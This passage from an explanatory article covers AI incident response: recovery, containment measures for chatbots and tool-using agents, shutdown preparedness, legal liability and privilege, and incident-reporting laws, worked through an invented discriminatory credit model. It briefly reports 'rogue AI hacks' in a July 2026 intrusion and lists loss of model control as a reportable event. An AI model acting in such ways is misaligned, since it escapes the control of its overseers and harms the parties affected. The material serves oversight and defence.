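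Keeping so much conversation creates a privacy risk. Microsoft notes that minimal logging and short retention protect privacy but leave investigators with less information, and it urges firms to resolve this conflict before an incident. Meghnagi and colleagues would keep the logs but treat them as sensitive data, with restricted access and fixed deletion dates.

### Recovery

Hall and his co-authors describe recovery as returning all affected systems to normal, with controls to prevent a repeat. That often means retraining or rebuilding the model, then testing that it performs at "documented preincident levels". That standard works for a model that has decayed or that someone has poisoned, but it would be a mistake for the lender, whose model was discriminatory from the first day. The lender needs a new standard, such as a maximum gap in approval rates between equally reliable borrowers,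 and the model has to meet it before the lender uses it again.

A repair can also break something else. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend rerunning the same set of tests, covering both attacks and ordinary use, after every repair. Microsoft adds a watch period after each stage of the repair, since one successful test proves little about a system whose answers vary. The lender could use the new model on a tenth of applications for two weeks before using it on the rest.

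Restoring the system does not help the women it refused. The lender can run their 350,000 applications through the corrected model and offer loans to those who now pass. It can do this only because it kept the original applications and results. Some of the women will have already borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, or lost the house or car they wanted to buy, and a late approval will not undo that.

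### Lessons learned

In *Phase VI* (2020) the team catalogs the incident data and remedies, revisits its earlier legal analysis, and considers which failures or attackers may come next. It reassesses both containment procedures, updates the plan, and rehearses it. Burt and Hall also suggest rewarding people who find faults, building AI teams with more varied experience, and strengthening "effective challenge" by independent reviewers. The lender adds a weekly comparison of approval rates and gives one named manager the authority to stop the model.

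CoSAI sets firmer deadlines. It calls for a review within one or two weeks of resolving the incident, an owner and a due date for each improvement, and tabletop exercises every quarter. It also wants the review to be "blameless", which seems to conflict with the 2023 O'Reilly chapter, where Hall and his co-authors warn that if nobody's job is at stake when a system fails, perhaps nobody really cares about its safety. Both concerns are valid, but they apply to different people. An analyst may keep quiet about the approval rates for fear of punishment, while an executive who faces no consequences may never pay for the test. A firm can protect anyone who reports a bad result and still hold executives responsible for whether the checks took place.

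### How well must the team understand the model?

In the O'Reilly article, Burt and Hall call transparency "a core requirement in every stage of incident response". They argue that a firm cannot clearly identify an incident, contain errors or repair them without understanding how the model makes decisions.

The lender's case supports this only in part. The lender found the disparity by counting approvals, and it could have switched off the model without understanding it. But its data scientists had to understand the model to find the input responsible and check that the replacement did not share it. An interpretable model would have made that work much faster, and might have exposed the problem before launch.

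Hall gave a reason for caution a few months after the article, when he told Practical AI that he had spent three years deep in explainable machine learning and "sadly" did not think opaque models were the problem with COMPAS or the British school grades. An appeals desk would have helped more than an explanation in both cases.

Microsoft says that harmful behavior in large generative models can arise from a combination of training data, later adjustments, retrieved documents and the user's own context, and that investigators may never isolate one defect. It advises firms to respond anyway, without waiting for a full explanation. This is sound advice for the credit model too, at least until the harm has stopped.

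### Generative models and agents

Like CoSAI's framework, Microsoft's guidance keeps most of the 2020 plan, including clear command, early containment and learning afterward. Both add detail about systems that Burt and Hall hardly considered. CoSAI's containment measures, for instance, depend on how the firm has built the system:

| Type of system | Containment measures in CoSAI's framework |
|---|---|
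| Basic chatbot | Check inputs, filter content, make answers less random |
| Chatbot with memory | Reset the memory, isolate the session, purge the conversation history |
| System that looks up documents | Quarantine the source, check what the system retrieves |
| Agent that uses tools | Disable tools, tighten authorization, cut permissions to the minimum |

Resetting an AI system's memory can erase the evidence of what went wrong, so CoSAI calls for forensic copies before containment. Microsoft puts stopping the harm first and runs the investigation alongside it. The order matters little for the lender, because copying a model file takes minutes. Microsoft's order is the safer default when a chatbot is giving thousands of people dangerous instructions, and a firm that logs continuously will lose less evidence by following it.

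Microsoft also sets a timetable. Responders try to reduce active harm within an hour by blocking known bad inputs or restricting access. Over the next 24 hours, they look for related cases and widen the blocks. The lasting repair has no fixed deadline. Microsoft also asks firms to plan breaks and handoffs for staff who must read violent or exploitative material, something the 2020 checklists do not mention.

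A single kill switch may be too crude for agents. Meghnagi and colleagues prefer graduated steps, such as revoking an agent's access to one data source within minutes while the rest of the application keeps running. In an abstract in NIST's workshop program *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity says containment has to work on what an agent may do, not on which part of the network it occupies. An effective response also requires clear authority for disruptive steps, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda. In CoSAI's sample chart, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, and an engineer carries it out.

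The newer guidance covers ordinary failures less thoroughly. CoSAI lists bias and drift as incidents, but all six of its worked playbooks deal with attacks. In May 2026 NIST proposed two lines of work, one on attacks against AI and another on misuse and malfunction that focuses particularly on national security and public safety. A discriminatory credit model fits neither very well. The 2020 checklists are still more useful to the lender than their successors.

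### Who has a plan, and do plans work?

Few firms appear ready to stop an AI system quickly. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 professionals in 2026, and only 12 percent said their organization had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and tested it regularly. According to ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 39 percent did not know whether such a process existed, and 56 percent did not know how long a halt would take. Some of them may work at firms with good plans, but plans they have never seen would be little help in an emergency. The poll covered only one part of preparation, so the share of firms with a working plan for all six phases could be even lower.

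Having a written response plan does not guarantee that an organization is ready to use it. In a 2026 survey of 600 senior security decision-makers by Sygnia, which sells incident response services, 99 percent of organizations had a formal plan, but 73 percent of the leaders said they would not be fully ready to carry it out if a major attack came the next day. TechTarget's *The incident response mistake 73% of leaders make* attributes this mainly to a lack of decision authority and unrehearsed escalation. The survey covered plans for cyberattacks, not AI failures.

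Evidence that AI response plans reduce harm is missing, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare the harm at firms with and without one. The security firm Kroll found AI-related security incidents at 89 percent of organizations with very low cyber maturity and 54 percent of those with very high maturity. That correlation is between general security and how often incidents happen, not how much damage a response plan prevents once an incident has begun. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined 638 reports on 48 AI incidents that had drawn a public response from the organization allegedly responsible, but a public statement is weak evidence of whether a plan worked.

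The case for the plan therefore rests on reasoning and on experience from other fields. The reasoning is strong for some steps. For example, the lender's 2,000 refusals a day stop sooner if someone can switch the model off and has a tested replacement ready. The reasoning is much weaker for the long lists of forensic tasks, which take time and skilled staff. A small firm could reasonably leave these until it can switch the model off and has a replacement ready.

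## Legal liability, confidentiality and reporting

After the lender switches off its credit model, it still has to answer for 200,000 wrongful refusals. Burt and Hall write in the O'Reilly article that it is "never too early" to involve legal and compliance staff in an AI project, because incidents can lead to lawsuits, fines and an insurer's refusal to pay. Engineers may also miss the legal problem, because technologists "don't understand where all the liabilities lie", as Burt told Heires.

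The timing of legal advice matters because a firm creates much of its liability before launch. The lender chose the model's inputs, wrote its privacy policy and skipped the test for discrimination months before anyone complained, so a lawyer brought in after the complaint could only defend those choices.

### Old laws, new technology

In 2020 the United States had no national AI law, and Burt was puzzled that so few people saw how much existing law applied to AI. Burt and Hall's first example is the "reasonable security" standard of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it treats a failure to take sensible precautions with people's data as unfair even if no statute lists those precautions. In 2019 the credit bureau Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to the FTC and other authorities over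 a data breach.

Every state also has a breach notification law, which requires firms to tell people when an outsider obtains certain personal data. Burt and Hall claim only that "some" AI incidents trigger these laws. An attacker who extracts patient records from a model might trigger one, but the lender's model does not, because nobody took any data.

On Practical AI, Burt added several other sources of liability:

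- **Discrimination.** Statutes forbid it in areas such as lending, but courts decide case by case how to weigh a model's usefulness against its unequal effects.
- **Privacy.** A firm can break the law by collecting data for one purpose and training a model on it for another.
- **Negligence and product liability.** These rules cover physical and emotional harm, and they apply to AI even though they never mention it.

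Hall said some of the firm's first cases involved local laws he would never have thought of. This supports the advice to call a lawyer early, since even a data scientist who can look up a famous federal statute is unlikely to search for a city ordinance.

### The Liability Triage checklist

Burt and Hall's checklist *Getting Started* (2020), subtitled "Liability Triage", has eight groups of questions. The last column of the table below applies them to the invented lender.

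| Questions about | What the answers establish | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the event is an incident under the firm's own policies | Whether the response plan applies | Yes, if the policy covers discrimination |
| Deadlines for containment, eradication and notices | How long the team has, and whether a legal clock is running | Containment is urgent, and lawyers must check the notices |
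| Reasonable security and safety standards for data, models and outputs | Exposure to the FTC and to negligence claims | Good on data, poor on outputs |
| Privacy policies, consumer notices, warranties and users' reasonable expectations | Whether the firm broke a promise | Bad, if it advertised fair decisions |
| Oversight of data collection, training, testing, deployment and auditing | Whether the firm can prove that it took care | The records show tests for accuracy only |
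| Outside suppliers | Whether someone else shares the blame | No, the lender built the model itself |
| Sensitive data, and decisions on credit, housing or jobs | Which special laws apply | Credit discrimination law |
| Legal, press, data science and forensic skills | Whom to call | Lawyers and data scientists first |

The questions help a lawyer see clearly where the firm could be liable. None of them covers who has been hurt, how badly, or whether the harm is continuing, so a team should deal with the model before working through this page. Only the item on credit, housing and employment decisions touches on discrimination.

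Honest answers can also be used against the firm. If an employee writes "we never compared approval rates for men and women", the applicants' lawyers will want that document. *Phase III*, the containment checklist, lists "previously generated documentation" as a possible source of liability.

### Whom to tell

The legal part of *Phase III* begins once the team has made a first estimate of the losses. The team assesses its liability under four headings: fairness, security, privacy, and a remainder that covers contracts, warranties and deceptive practices. It then decides whether to alert:

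1. the FBI or other law enforcement
2. federal regulators, such as the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA)
3. state regulators and attorneys general
4. customers, business partners, the federal government's cyber emergency team and the public AI incident databases

Each step applies "if necessary or appropriate", but Burt and Hall do not explain how to decide. A lawyer can look up whether a statute or contract makes a notice necessary. Deciding whether one is appropriate is harder. The lender has no attacker to report to the FBI, and no general US law requires a lender to report its own discriminatory model. But it must contact the women it refused in order to offer them loans, and some will ask why it changed its decision. A regulator may also be less forgiving if it first learns of the problem from a journalist.

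In *Responding to AI Incidents*, a presentation by the law firm Mayer Brown, Bruder, Lilley and Driscoll point out that how a company classifies an event can determine whether it has to report it. They also expect that AI incidents will be hard to explain to regulators who have little experience with them.

The checklist covers legal privilege last, under preparing for damage to the firm's reputation, which is too late. A firm can lose privilege over an analysis by giving it to a regulator, so its lawyers need to decide what to protect before the firm sends its first notice.

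### The transparency paradox

Burt had argued for legal privilege in *The AI Transparency Paradox*, published by Harvard Business Review in December 2019. Information about how a model works helps a firm find and correct faults, but it can also help an attacker fool the model, a competitor copy it or a plaintiff sue over it. For example, the analysis that exposed the credit history input is also evidence that the lender could have found the problem before launch.

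Burt wanted firms to weigh the drawbacks of transparency when they decide who may see what, according to a passage quoted in The Next Web's *Researchers were about to solve AI’s black box problem* (2019). He was not arguing against transparency itself. He proposed using legal privilege, which he said encourages clients "to fully understand their risks rather than to hide any potential wrongdoings". Lawyers already managed the response to many cyberattacks, and Burt wanted them to do the same for AI. The Next Web objected that this would mean "trading a technical black box for a legal one".

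The most detailed account of how this would work is *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, by Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke of Luminos.Law, the later name of Burt and Hall's firm, bnh.ai. It discusses red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. Most courts look at a document's primary purpose. Privilege can apply if that purpose was legal advice, but not if it was ordinary business, even if a lawyer was copied in. Outside experts can be covered if they help the lawyer understand technical facts, which matters for a firm like bnh.ai because Hall is not a lawyer.

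Eichen and colleagues recommend following the retailer Target, which ran two separate investigations after a data breach. One was for the business. The other, directed by outside lawyers, was for obtaining legal advice, and the court protected it from disclosure. The lender could likewise have its data scientists find and repair the fault while a different team, working for its lawyers, assesses how many women could sue and under which laws.

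Privilege offers limited protection because it covers communications, not facts. The applicants' lawyers can still question employees about what the model did, and the gap in approval rates appears in the lender's ordinary records. Eichen and colleagues also acknowledge that no court had ruled directly on privilege for AI red teaming when they wrote.

Courts have rejected looser claims of privilege. Lawfare's *What's Good for Litigation Isn't Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* recounts how a federal court ordered the law firm Clark Hill to hand over an expert's analysis of a breach of the firm's systems. In February 2026 another court refused to protect legal research that a defendant had done with an AI tool on his own initiative and then sent to his lawyers, according to BCLP's *Protecting Privilege and Confidentiality When Using AI Tools* (2026). An engineer who asks a chatbot whether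 the credit model broke the law could create the same problem.

### What secrecy costs

The argument for confidentiality is that people will not look hard for faults if their notes may end up in court. Eichen and colleagues say that thorough testing leaves "a considerable paper trail", which gives companies a reason not to test thoroughly. The triage questions show why this is plausible.

The evidence on the other side is better. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than sixty people who deal with cyberattacks, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. They found that lawyers often limited how much investigators could talk to the client's staff and told them not to recommend improvements to the client's defenses. Lawyers also frequently refused to give insurers, regulators or police anything in writing, and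 increasingly told investigators not to write a final report.

Interviews cannot show how often this happens, and the study is about cyberattacks. But Burt wanted AI teams to copy cybersecurity practice, and a response team without a report or recommendations has very little to work with in the "lessons learned" phase. The lender's next model could repeat the mistake because the people building it never saw the findings.

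Running two investigations avoids the worst of this, as long as the business investigation produces a full written report. The lender pays for both and accepts that the applicants' lawyers may get the report. If a small firm can afford only one investigation, it should choose the one that fixes the model.

Schwarcz and colleagues instead propose changing the law to protect incident response documents whether or not a lawyer was involved, while requiring firms to disclose specific evidence and analysis. Firms would then have no reason to put lawyers in charge of a technical investigation, so lawyers may dislike the proposal.

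Burt and Hall's firm sold the legal help that the checklists call for, and Burt's software company, Luminos, now sells a Legal Privilege Manager that lets clients "assert privilege over documentation about" their AI risks. These commercial interests don't make the advice wrong, but they are a reason to be more skeptical of the claim that lawyers need to direct the investigation than of the claim that they need to be consulted.

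### Sharing incidents

In the O'Reilly article, Burt and Hall also ask organizations to report AI incidents publicly "where feasible", and compare this with the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) database, where security researchers list flaws in software. They concede that liability may make public reporting difficult. On Practical AI, Burt said of AI failures that "there's no incentive for anyone to share" them, and compared the situation to hacking before breach notification laws.

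The comparison with CVE is only partly right. A CVE entry typically concerns a product that many organizations use, and its maker can often release a fix before the details are published. Publishing a flaw in a widely used language model could help in the same way. But the lender's model belongs to one company. Publishing its flaw would teach other lenders only that credit history can act as a proxy for sex, and would alert the women it refused that they have a legal claim.

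Eichen and colleagues later wrote that "the safest course of action" was to give regulators and the public little or nothing based on red teaming. They were writing about tests, not incidents, but a client who took that advice would have little to contribute to a public database. A firm could reconcile the two positions by publishing the facts of an incident and keeping its lawyers' analysis private. Publishing those facts would still invite lawsuits, so few firms are likely to do it voluntarily.

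### Enforcement since 2020

Burt said on the podcast that data scientists and lawyers could work out good practices together, but he thought it more likely that regulators would lose patience and impose strict rules. Hall expected AI and the law to be on a "collision course" for a decade or two.

The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, settled in December 2023, fits Burt and Hall's account of existing law well. Rite Aid had used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. The FTC said Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it or tracked false matches afterward. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance and had to delete the images and any algorithms built from them. Fenwick's *Top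 10 Considerations for In-House Counsel on Privacy and Data Protection* warns that regulators have ordered the destruction of models built on improperly obtained data. Such an order could cost a company more than a fine if the model is its product.

A Massachusetts case from July 2025 resembles that of the invented lender. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest Operations, a student loan company, had failed to test its AI underwriting for unfair effects. The state said that one input, the average default rate at the applicant's college, put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Earnest paid $2.5 million and agreed to adopt written AI policies, run fair-lending tests and report to the attorney general. Both cases were settled, so no court decided whether the companies had broken the law.

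Enforcement has not risen steadily, however. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects alone, the theory that would matter most to the lender. In December 2025 the FTC withdrew an order it had imposed a year earlier on Rytr, an AI writing service. Burt and Hall were right that existing law would apply to AI, but they did not foresee how much enforcement would depend on who was in office. States can still act when federal agencies do not, as Massachusetts did.

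### Who must report now

Burt and Hall's prediction of AI-specific law also came true, though not in the form they mentioned. They cited the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have covered many ordinary companies but has never passed Congress. California, New York and Illinois have instead enacted new reporting laws for companies that train the most powerful models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

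| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Serious incidents | National market surveillance authority | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Scheduled |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's provider | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | In force since August 2025 |
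| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if death or serious injury is imminent | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

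In New York, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, far more than a bank or hospital would use to build one. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) lists some of the events that count if they cause death or injury, such as loss of control of a model or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the model). The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) starts the 72 hours when the developer decides that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe it, so a developer cannot delay the deadline by putting off a formal decision. IRMI notes that the attorney general enforces the act and that private citizens cannot sue under it.

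Because of its narrow definitions, California's law did not cover the OpenAI intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Governor Gavin Newsom responded in September with an executive order. Its provisions included a November 16 deadline for state agencies to draw up recommendations on expanded incident reporting, according to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. On November 18 the state announced its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight, but the 15-day rule remains law for now. Moses also notes that a US Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws.

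These laws also don't create the public record that Burt and Hall wanted. Both states exempt incident reports from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) reported that California legislators and the governor can see them, but possibly with trade secrets removed. The public will have to rely on anonymized annual summaries, the first of which is due on January 1, 2027 in California and a year later in New York. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange the confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would help officials see patterns, but a company with a similar model would learn nothing from it.

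The EU's rules for high-risk systems come closest to covering the firms that Burt and Hall advise, because they apply to credit scoring and many medical devices. A company that only uses such a system must also report a serious incident to the provider and the authorities. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

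If the invented lender operated in Europe after that, its model's breach of rules that protect fundamental rights would probably count as a serious incident. As the model's provider, the lender would have 15 days to report it. In the United States, it would have nothing to report under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. A hospital that used a faulty tumor model might have to report under much older rules. If the model is a regulated medical device and may have contributed to a death, the hospital has 10 working days to tell the FDA and the manufacturer.
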